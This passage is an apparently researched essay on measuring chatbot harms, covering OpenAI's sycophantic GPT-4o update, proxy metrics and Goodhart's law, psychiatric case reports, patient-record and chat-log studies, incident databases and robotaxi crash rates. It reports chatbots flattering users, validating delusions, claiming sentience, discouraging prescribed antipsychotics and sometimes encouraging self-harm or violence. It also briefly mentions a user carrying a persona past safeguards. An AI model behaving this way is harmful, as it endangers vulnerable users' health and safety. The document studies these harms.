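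Adding the signal seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that the training gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

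Before launch, the update did well in A/B tests and on most of OpenAI's offline tests, which grade a model on prepared questions. Employees told the two journalists that this candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The only warning came from people who had talked with the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, and a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later said this decision was wrong.

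The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

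OpenAI caught the problem quickly because the flattery was absurd, but a milder form survived the rollback. The restored version dated from late March, and Altman said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced", which was true compared with the version it had withdrawn. Nobody knows how many people either version harmed, because the A/B tests recorded whether users liked the answers and not what happened to those users afterwards.

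OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It said it would also add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers more say, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

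These changes make it easier to stop a bad launch, but they did not remove the pressure to increase use. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

### Why a proxy gets worse when a company optimises it

A metric that tracks welfare well when a company adopts it can become unreliable once the company has trained a model on it. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

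Suppose that a chatbot's thumbs-up score equals its usefulness plus its flattery, and that its effect on welfare equals its usefulness minus its flattery. If the spread in usefulness among early versions is three times the spread in flattery, and the two are unrelated, the correlation between score and welfare is 0.8, so it makes sense to pick the version with the highest score. But training raises the score in whatever way is easiest. Once usefulness becomes hard to improve, new versions differ mainly in flattery. If the spread in flattery is now three times the spread in usefulness, the correlation is −0.8, and the version with the highest score is likely to be one of the worst. A company that had checked the metric against welfare at the start would have found a strong positive relationship and might never have checked again.

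Meta measured a case of this while trying to increase engagement with its chatbot. It could not train the chatbot directly on engagement, so Nie and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. When a new version of the chatbot was successful, the reward model had typically scored its answers above the old version's 50–65% of the time. For version 12, the figure was 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal testers' conversations. In the A/B test, version 12 barely changed the breadth of engagement and reduced its depth by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep the reward model's figure below 65%.

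One failed version is weak evidence for a precise threshold. But Meta could discover the failure within a week because it was also measuring engagement, the outcome it wanted. A company that wanted to improve welfare but measured only engagement could not have detected its failure this way.

### What could replace them

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer at least one mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. They imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the chatbot says the person is probably just busy. Over several weeks, these answers delay an honest look at the situation. Ratings of individual answers cannot capture that delay, because no single answer is wrong and the user may like all of them.

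One alternative is to ask people days or weeks later whether they regret what they did or wish they had seen something sooner. This requires consent and follow-up, and the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Someone in hospital is unlikely to reply, and a user with a delusion may report no regret. A chatbot could also reduce regret without helping anybody, by avoiding advice on hard decisions or by persuading people that their decisions were right.

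A cheaper method is a reflective survey, which asks people how much time they want to spend with a product so that the company can compare this with how much they do spend. In the two-selves model, the difference is exactly the part of the session driven by impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this difference, since it is also zero for people who never use the product. They suggest using surveys to check whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, because surveys produce far less data than clicks do. The timing and wording of the questions matter. A company that asks people just after a pleasant exchange could get a flattering result, because it would be measuring the impulsive self again.

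A third option is a validated well-being scale, a questionnaire that researchers have tested for consistency and for agreement with other evidence about people's lives. Anderson and colleagues recommend existing ones such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. These capture more of what matters than a question about the product, but a chatbot is a small part of most people's lives, so its effect on the score will usually be small. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of a twentieth of a standard deviation. A developer could also run several scales and publish only the best result, or hide a loss in an average. For example, scores of 9 for health, 9 for finances and 1 for relationships average 6.3, which sounds acceptable. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses the geometric mean,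 which would reduce this to 4.3, but the benchmark grades a model's answers rather than its users' well-being.

Life outcomes such as sleep, employment, friendships and hospital visits are the hardest to fake through pleasant conversation, but they are slow to appear, and collecting them may require access to private records. Ruan and colleagues propose combining surveys with administrative data, partly because surveys are too slow and costly for companies adopting AI quickly. They acknowledge that such data can be ambiguous. More use of mental health services could mean more people are ill or more ill people are getting help, and medical spending is a poor proxy for medical need for similar reasons. Developers could choose whichever interpretation suits them. The framework covers six dimensions of well-being, but nobody has validated it in a field trial.

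Using any of these measures to train a model is harder than using them to evaluate one. If a user's life satisfaction falls over a month, it is unclear which of several hundred answers contributed. Anderson and colleagues suggest comparing whole conversations by how they turned out, which takes a lot of work. It takes less work to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The easiest method is to score single answers for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. But these scores are a new proxy, and a model could learn to put "how do you think she feels?" in every reply without helping anyone. A developer therefore needs to keep at least one measure of welfare out of training to detect when the proxies have stopped working.

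### The charge of paternalism

Some may object that adults can decide for themselves what is good for them. If people like a flattering chatbot, a company that gives them a stern one because of a well-being score is imposing its own values. The same objection applies to the two-selves model, which treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real interests. Someone who stays up late talking to a chatbot because they think it's worth it may be right, even if they regret it in the morning.

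When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they felt they had lost a friend. The company later let users choose among several personalities. In early 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and users protested again, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people.

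They could have become attached to GPT-4o because it was good for them or because it was hard to stop using. Losing it could also harm them, compared with being allowed to keep it. Ruan and colleagues cite research suggesting that for heavily dependent users an update can feel like losing a loved one. OpenAI could have learned more by letting a randomly chosen half of these users keep the model for a few more months and comparing how the two groups fared. Without such a comparison, both the users who said they needed GPT-4o and the critics who said it was bad for them were guessing.

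The objection is a strong argument against taking away something people have deliberately chosen, but a much weaker one against measuring welfare, since asking users what they regret takes their judgement seriously. It is also a weak defence of HH, because no user had asked for more flattery. A company has to choose some default, and OpenAI chose HH for everyone based on what a small group had liked.

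Anderson and colleagues try to answer the objection by making their well-being mode optional. Users could choose whether the chatbot simply carries out requests, thinks through problems with them or challenges them. It would give reasons when it disagreed, and users could overrule it or switch modes. Anderson and colleagues concede that labels and defaults would still steer people. Their answer seems good for most users, but it may fail those at greatest risk, because a person in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to choose a mode that questions the delusion and can turn that mode off.

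One partial solution is to let people set limits in advance, while they are thinking clearly. Some platforms already let users add break reminders to their feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that these choices can also help detect harm, because if more people ask for reminders as a platform becomes more engaging, the extra engagement is probably making them worse off.

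## Case reports, patient records and donated chat logs

A new harm usually comes to light through individual cases, such as when a psychiatrist writes up an unusual patient or a family shares a chat log with a reporter. Drug safety agencies routinely judge similar reports about people who fell ill after taking a medicine, and their methods work reasonably well for chatbots too.

### Judging a single case

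An assessor of a suspected drug reaction asks whether the harm began at a plausible time after the patient took the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped ("dechallenge"), whether it returned when the patient resumed ("rechallenge"), and whether anything else could explain it. The WHO-UMC system, a guide for drug safety centres, grades reports by the answers. A case is "probable" if the timing is reasonable, the patient improved after stopping, and other causes are unlikely. It is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but an illness or another drug could also explain what happened. Most reports fall into these two grades. According to the guide, no such system can measure how much a drug contributed to the event.

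A "certain" case must also involve a specific, objective disorder or a recognised effect of the drug, such as a severe allergic reaction immediately after a dose. Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, can look much the same whether it comes from sleep loss, drugs or bipolar disorder. A case of psychosis involving a chatbot could therefore hardly qualify as "certain", however well doctors documented it.

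*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania. She had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and a stimulant. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she started using GPT-4o and asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but it also listed traces of his life online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. During another sleepless night it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

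| Question | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm follow exposure? | Her conviction grew during a night of talking with ChatGPT | She was already short of sleep and taking a stimulant |
| Did it ease when she stopped? | Her delusions resolved during a seven-day hospital stay | Doctors gave her antipsychotics and a sleep aid, and withheld the stimulant |
| Did it return when she resumed? | She relapsed three months later, after going back to heavy use | She had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling |

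On these facts the case is "possible". The relapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT was by then running on GPT-5, which Ms. A found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues judge that her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists the case in a table as showing relapse when the patient returned to the chatbot after stopping antipsychotics. That summary leaves out the stimulant and the lost sleep, which a reader needs to know about to judge the relapse.

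The neuropsychiatrist Amandeep Jutla, who was not involved in the case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. That is surely right, but ChatGPT could have harmed Ms. A without being the sole cause. If she would have stayed well without it, it harmed her, even if more sleep would also have kept her well. The chat log cannot show whether she would have stayed well without ChatGPT. It does support the narrower conclusion of Pierre and colleagues that ChatGPT helped to form her delusions. A television doesn't contribute in this way when a patient believes it is sending secret messages.

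### Cases with fewer explanations

A single case can establish more when the claim is narrow. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. They consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness. But the transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed, and he told the doctors that a chatbot's advice had influenced his refusal. The advice and the refusal concerned the same drug and happened close together in time, so this link is easier to believe than a link between a chatbot and psychosis. However, mania often makes people refuse treatment, and this man refused olanzapine again weeks later, after his family and doctors had restricted his use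 of chatbots.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report a similar problem in a 19-year-old who was psychotic before his heavy chatbot use began. His chatbot, which he called Noah, agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections and helped him cut down on the chatbot. His delusions weakened over about three months, but because both changes happened together, it's unclear how much each one helped.

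Laboratory tests can sometimes identify part of the cause. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who became paranoid and began hallucinating because of bromide poisoning. He had started a health experiment after consulting ChatGPT. Bromide is a known poison that doctors can test for, so the only uncertain step is whether he would have tried the experiment without the chatbot.

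The case that is hardest to attribute to other causes involves a Danish student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He used no drugs, and his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. During weeks of intense use, ChatGPT supported his growing belief that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He and his psychiatrists believe this would not have happened without ChatGPT. They may be right, but he was also under severe stress from illness in his family, and a first manic episode can occur at his age without chatbot use. It is also unclear how stopping ChatGPT would have affected him. He kept using it in hospital while he seemed to improve, and later said that he had still been psychotic at discharge but had known what to say to get out.

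### Many reports together

According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, it typically takes more than one report to identify a safety signal, meaning evidence of a possible new harm that deserves investigation. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people had submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. About half of those who submitted reports wrote about themselves, and the others wrote about a relative, partner or friend. Raters with clinical experience found delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. The raters worked in pairs, and the two agreed on whether delusions were present in only 71% of reports. A third person settled their disagreements.

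Reports of earlier psychiatric diagnoses also depended on who was writing. Of the people writing about themselves, 55% mentioned one, compared with 9% of those writing about someone else. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Someone who read only the accounts from relatives and friends could easily conclude that chatbots mostly harm people with no psychiatric history.

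Most of the dated cases began between April and September 2025, around and after OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. That timing would fit the model having contributed, but it could also reflect growing chatbot use or the form's opening in August 2025, when people easily remembered events from that spring and summer. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as preliminary signal detection and make no claim about prevalence or cause.

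### Searching patient records

Patient records do not depend on someone deciding to report a harm. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, of Aarhus University in Denmark, searched about 10.7 million clinical notes from the records of 53,974 people who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants or misspellings of each, which they generated with ChatGPT. These terms appeared in 181 notes about 126 patients.

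Two of the researchers read these notes independently and resolved their differences. They found 38 patients whose notes were compatible with potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use. Delusions were the main problem for 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. Smaller numbers had problems such as mania, obsessions, depression and anxiety. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to learn about their illness, for talk therapy or for company, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. These counts cannot show whether chatbots did more harm than good overall, because staff had more reason to record a problem than a constructive use.

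Thirty-eight of the 53,974 Danish patients is 0.07%. OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania is the same only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted symptoms whatever their cause. The Danish figure is not a harm rate either, because nobody knows how many of the patients used a chatbot.

The true number of affected patients could be much higher. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would miss a note that mentioned only "AI" or the companion app Replika. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. The Danish student mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the emergency department, but nobody followed it up. About six months after discharge, he saw a newspaper article about chatbot delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the log only after that.

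But the 38 may also include people whom no chatbot harmed. The researchers counted patients who had delusions about a chatbot or had asked one about suicide methods. Someone with a delusion about ChatGPT might have had one about television twenty years ago. The notes don't show how these patients would have fared without chatbots, as the researchers acknowledge. Mentions of chatbots rose over the period, which could reflect more use, more harm or more attentive staff. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff awareness but suspects that the study found only "the tip of the iceberg".

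Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Among those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis, 28 who had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 who used chatbots without apparent problems. Of the patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those who used chatbots without apparent problems.

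Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Doctors may also search harder for a trigger when a patient first becomes psychotic, and so record chatbot use that they would ignore in someone with a long history. The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in three of the 28 affected patients, all three previously healthy, and worsened existing symptoms in 18. Bergson and colleagues put the prevalence of "AI psychosis" at 0.013% and write that this "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, although OpenAI's figure is about five times as high and measures something different in a different population.

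### Donated chat logs

Clinical notes contain little of what a chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey that the team publicised on social media and by word of mouth, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

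After reading samples, the team wrote 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, covering sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, users' mental health, and self-harm or violence. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Two researchers also checked by hand every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They rejected 12 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 51 of the 133 for violent ones.

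More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5% of their messages the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged the thoughts in 33.3%, although another passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement. The suicide and violence percentages are based on only 69 and 82 user messages, respectively.

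The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that any of this was unusual. GPT-4o may have flattered users who were doing well just as often. One of the sycophancy codes covers summarising what the user has just said. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, but it is common in harmless conversations too. The team kept only logs that contained delusions, so the frequency of delusions in the study cannot be used to estimate how common they are among chatbot users in general. To find out which behaviours predict harm, researchers would need logs from people who used the same models just as heavily over the same months and stayed well.

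Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic talk could keep people in a conversation, or people already absorbed in one could be more likely to express romantic interest.

### Who leads whom

A sceptic could argue that the users brought their delusions with them and the chatbots merely echoed them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this with logs from the same 19 people. In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and its influence fades with every turn. For the user's messages, the model has this form:

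log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + a × (fading influence of the chatbot's delusional messages) + b × (fading influence of the user's own)

A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. Removing the term with a made the model fit the logs far worse, though it would have made little difference if chatbots only echoed their users. Users influenced the chatbot strongly, but that influence faded quickly. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest of all when added up over time.

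This test shows that the chatbot's past messages help predict the user's next one, even when the statistical model already includes the user's own past messages. A worsening manic episode, or a turn to a stranger topic, could affect both sides of the conversation and produce the same pattern without the chatbot influencing the user. The labelling could also exaggerate the influence. The model that labelled each message saw the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made an ambiguous answer from the user look delusional too. An experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour would settle whether it influences the user, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to run one on delusions.

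### Lawsuits

Courts can compel evidence that researchers rarely see, including full transcripts, internal company documents and testimony under oath. The company's lawyers also have a strong incentive to look for other explanations of the harm, such as an earlier illness or drug use, and to question witnesses about them, so the evidence gets more scrutiny than most case reports do.

Much of this evidence becomes public only if a lawsuit gets far enough. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. According to a summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, the suits allege that ChatGPT caused psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide. A complaint gives one side's account, its lawyers choose which messages to quote, and a settlement can keep the rest private.

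A court may also decide a case without answering the causal question. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a man who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II, reportedly under the influence of a Replika chatbot. The judge found that he was psychotic but still criminally responsible, which does not establish whether he would have gone without the chatbot.

Lawsuits also overrepresent certain kinds of harm. A lawyer is more likely to take a case with a death or other grave injury, a surviving chat log and a company that can pay. Someone who has lost touch with their friends over two years has a weak case. The number of lawsuits therefore reflects the law and lawyers' choices more than how often chatbots harm people.

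### How a harm unfolds

Case evidence is most useful for showing that something can happen at all. One transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot can discourage a psychotic patient from taking prescribed medicine, even if the total number of conversations is unknown.

Cases also show the order of events. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that in publicly reported cases the risk seldom appears at a single tipping point, and that some users drift towards delusions over days or weeks. One of the 19 people in the donated logs began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Developers would miss this kind of change if they tested only single replies. Another person asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into a series of new conversations. Developers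 would miss this if they assumed that a new conversation gives the user a fresh start. Researchers can build both patterns into tests of later models once they have found them in the logs.

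## Incident databases and crash rates

A single case can show that a harm happens, but learning whether it is becoming more common requires counting cases. Two public collections try to do this for AI harms of every kind. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each gathers its material.

Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), mostly news articles they have read about something going wrong. By mid-2026 they had made 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Human editors had grouped the submissions by event into 1,460 incidents.

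The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automatic. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about AI-related events, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and everything else. The monitor had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by the same time. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it can count an article published a week after the first reports as a second incident. It also picks up general stories about trends.

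The monitor logged the Danish study of patient records as an incident. The AI-generated entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, states that chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". But the researchers had acknowledged that the notes could not establish the cause. A notice warns readers not to treat the page's contents as the OECD's official view. The entry adds one incident to the monitor's total, just as a story about one man in hospital would.

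An event enters either collection only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part, records it and passes the record to someone who will publish it. The database must then pick up the report and judge that it meets the definition of an incident. If half of all harms got through each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would get through them all. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in English gets through easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the problem.

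It is also unclear what should count as one incident, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among the unsolved questions. If the same failure recurs, or one model harms many people slightly, an editor could record one incident or thousands.

### What a rising count can mean

The number of incidents in a database is roughly a product of three things:

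recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that get recorded

A database's count of chatbot incidents could rise from 10 one year to 60 the next without chatbots becoming more dangerous per use, if people used them three times as much and journalists became twice as likely to write about each incident. More articles about an event can also raise the count by giving an automatic system more chances to list it twice.

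Incident databases can attract press attention. In early 2026 the AIID published a blog post stating that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a story about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents this episode as a sign of strong public demand for such statements and of the need to make them carefully.

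Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three factors for one kind of harm. They asked how many US conversations included a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a user seeking support.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
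| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a poor response | 60% | 33% |

The number of OECD entries rose nearly tenfold, but they contained only one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Two general stories in the AIID each referred to thousands of people or more, which raised its estimated number of harms from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. On the other estimates, the total number of poor responses rose but the rate per conversation fell, so Mengesha and colleagues classed the harm as "mitigating".

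That conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's data. The company had reported that 0.15% of users a week had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning, and had graded how well successive models responded to difficult conversations about suicide. Mengesha and colleagues applied both to every chatbot in the country. The whole fall from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's grades for its own models, and nobody knows whether its competitors improved as much. After allowing for errors in its estimates, the team put the probability of "mitigating" at 59% and the probability that the problem was getting worse per conversation at 10%. The figures also count poor responses, which are a hazard, but don't measure what happened to the users who received them.

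### Checking news reports against official ones

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not wait for exact counts, so health agencies divided it into broad phases such as acceleration, peak and decline. Abraham and colleagues tried the same approach on AI incidents. They defined six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and wrote a program that assigns each month to a phase based on the number of incidents and whether it was rising.

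The team used driverless cars to check the program, because California requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. They compared 75 incidents from the AIID with the collisions in the state's records. The AIID had between zero and four incidents a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (r = 0.12), and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for late news coverage did not raise the correlation much.

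When the program sorted both series into phases, they matched in 15.3% of 85 months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, runs from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of this failure was built into the comparison. The AIID had no incidents at all in 46 of the months, whereas companies reported at least one collision every month, so those months could never match. But only 13 of the other 39 matched, against about eight expected by chance. (The paper dates the comparison to January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months and not 85, so one of these details must be wrong.)

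The program also looked for dates when the level of incidents shifted. It found five in the official reports and three in the AIID, and two of the dates coincided. The shifts found only in the official reports, in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, probably reflect the pandemic and the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

Abraham and colleagues recovered some of what the program missed by reading the stories themselves. They excluded Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising those cars, and concentrated on California. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and the October 2023 incident after which Cruise left the market. They consider that the Cruise dates recover the period of greatest risk in the official data, but the match is loose, since the nearest shifts in that data are in December 2021 and August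 2023. The researchers also knew the industry's history when they read the stories, so a fairer test would use experts who had not seen the official reports. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading found changes in the number of cars on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

Most AI harms have no equivalent of California's records. For deepfakes, the team measured exposure by the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked popular deepfake tools, and found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before raw counts surged. The result held across many changes to the program's settings. It could still be wrong, though, because this kind of analysis had just failed in the domain where it could be checked.

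### Finding signals without exposure data

Drug-safety agencies often don't know how many people took a medicine, or what share of side effects doctors and patients report. So they use disproportionality analysis, which compares reports only with other reports and doesn't require the number of users. An analyst calculates the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction, then divides it by the share for all other drugs in the same database.

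The same method could work for chatbots. Suppose a consumer agency has 400 complaints about one product, 40 of which mention delusions, and 4,000 complaints about other products, 80 of which do.

reporting ratio = (40 / 400) ÷ (80 / 4,000) = 10% ÷ 2% = 5

A ratio this high is unlikely to be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 7.2. A common rule of thumb for medicines is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are three or more reports, and the excess is statistically significant. The imaginary chatbot meets all three conditions.

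The ratio means that people who complain about this product are five times as likely to mention delusions as people who complain about its competitors. The product may not cause delusions five times as often, because publicity could be the reason for the difference. Of the product's 400 complaints, 360 are about something else. If delusions made up the usual 2% of its complaints, there would be about seven delusion complaints alongside those 360. A newspaper story that named the product and described a user who lost touch with reality would need to prompt only 33 more people to report delusions to raise the ratio to 5. Those 33 may be describing real delusions, but users of other chatbots may have had just as many and not connected them to the chatbot because they read no such story.

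The ratio can also miss real harm. If a billing mistake brought in 1,600 complaints, 40 of the product's 2,000 complaints would be about delusions, and the ratio would be exactly 1. The signal would vanish even though nobody's mental health had improved. A product that caused ten times the usual amount of every kind of harm would also have a ratio of 1, because its mix of complaints would be normal.

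Analysts can check whether publicity affected the ratio by recalculating it using only complaints that arrived before the story appeared. They can also compare the product with others that received similar coverage, or read the complaints for details that the story did not contain. The ratio helps analysts decide, quickly and at little expense, which of many possible harms to investigate first, but even after these checks it is not a harm rate.

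The method needs a large pool of reports about many products, all coded the same way. A company that sees only complaints about its own chatbot has nothing to compare them with. Mengesha and colleagues also found that most AI systems fall outside any reporting scheme.

### Crashes per mile

Harm from driverless cars is easier to measure than harm from other AI systems. A crash happens at a known time and place and usually leaves physical damage. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies, under a standing order, to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Distance driven is a natural measure of exposure.

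Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, publishes its mileage by city. Through June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. Both figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

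The 95% reduction corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three and human drivers would have had about 58. A percentage based on three events can change a lot by chance. But even if Waymo's true average over that distance was nearly nine crashes, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval, it would still be about 85% below the human figure. The comparison is therefore more likely to be wrong because of an error in the human figure than because of chance.

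People don't tell the police about every scraped bumper, but companies that run driverless cars have to report even very minor contacts. In 45% of the federally reported crashes that Waymo analysed, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing those reports directly with police records would make the cars look far worse than they are. In a study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) therefore either raised the human crash count to allow for unreported crashes or used research in which sensors on people's cars had recorded minor collisions.

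The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, instead reduced the driverless count. Its researchers read the descriptions of 1,692 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only about 22% qualified, even including doubtful cases. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for the driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers, over nearly 50 million miles.

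This comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because it compares Waymo's reportable crashes with the crashes that human drivers actually reported, and some drivers don't report theirs. The 81% reduction that IIHS found in injury crashes is biased in the other direction. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains, robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are in them to get hurt. The reduction in all crashes doesn't have this bias and is still large.

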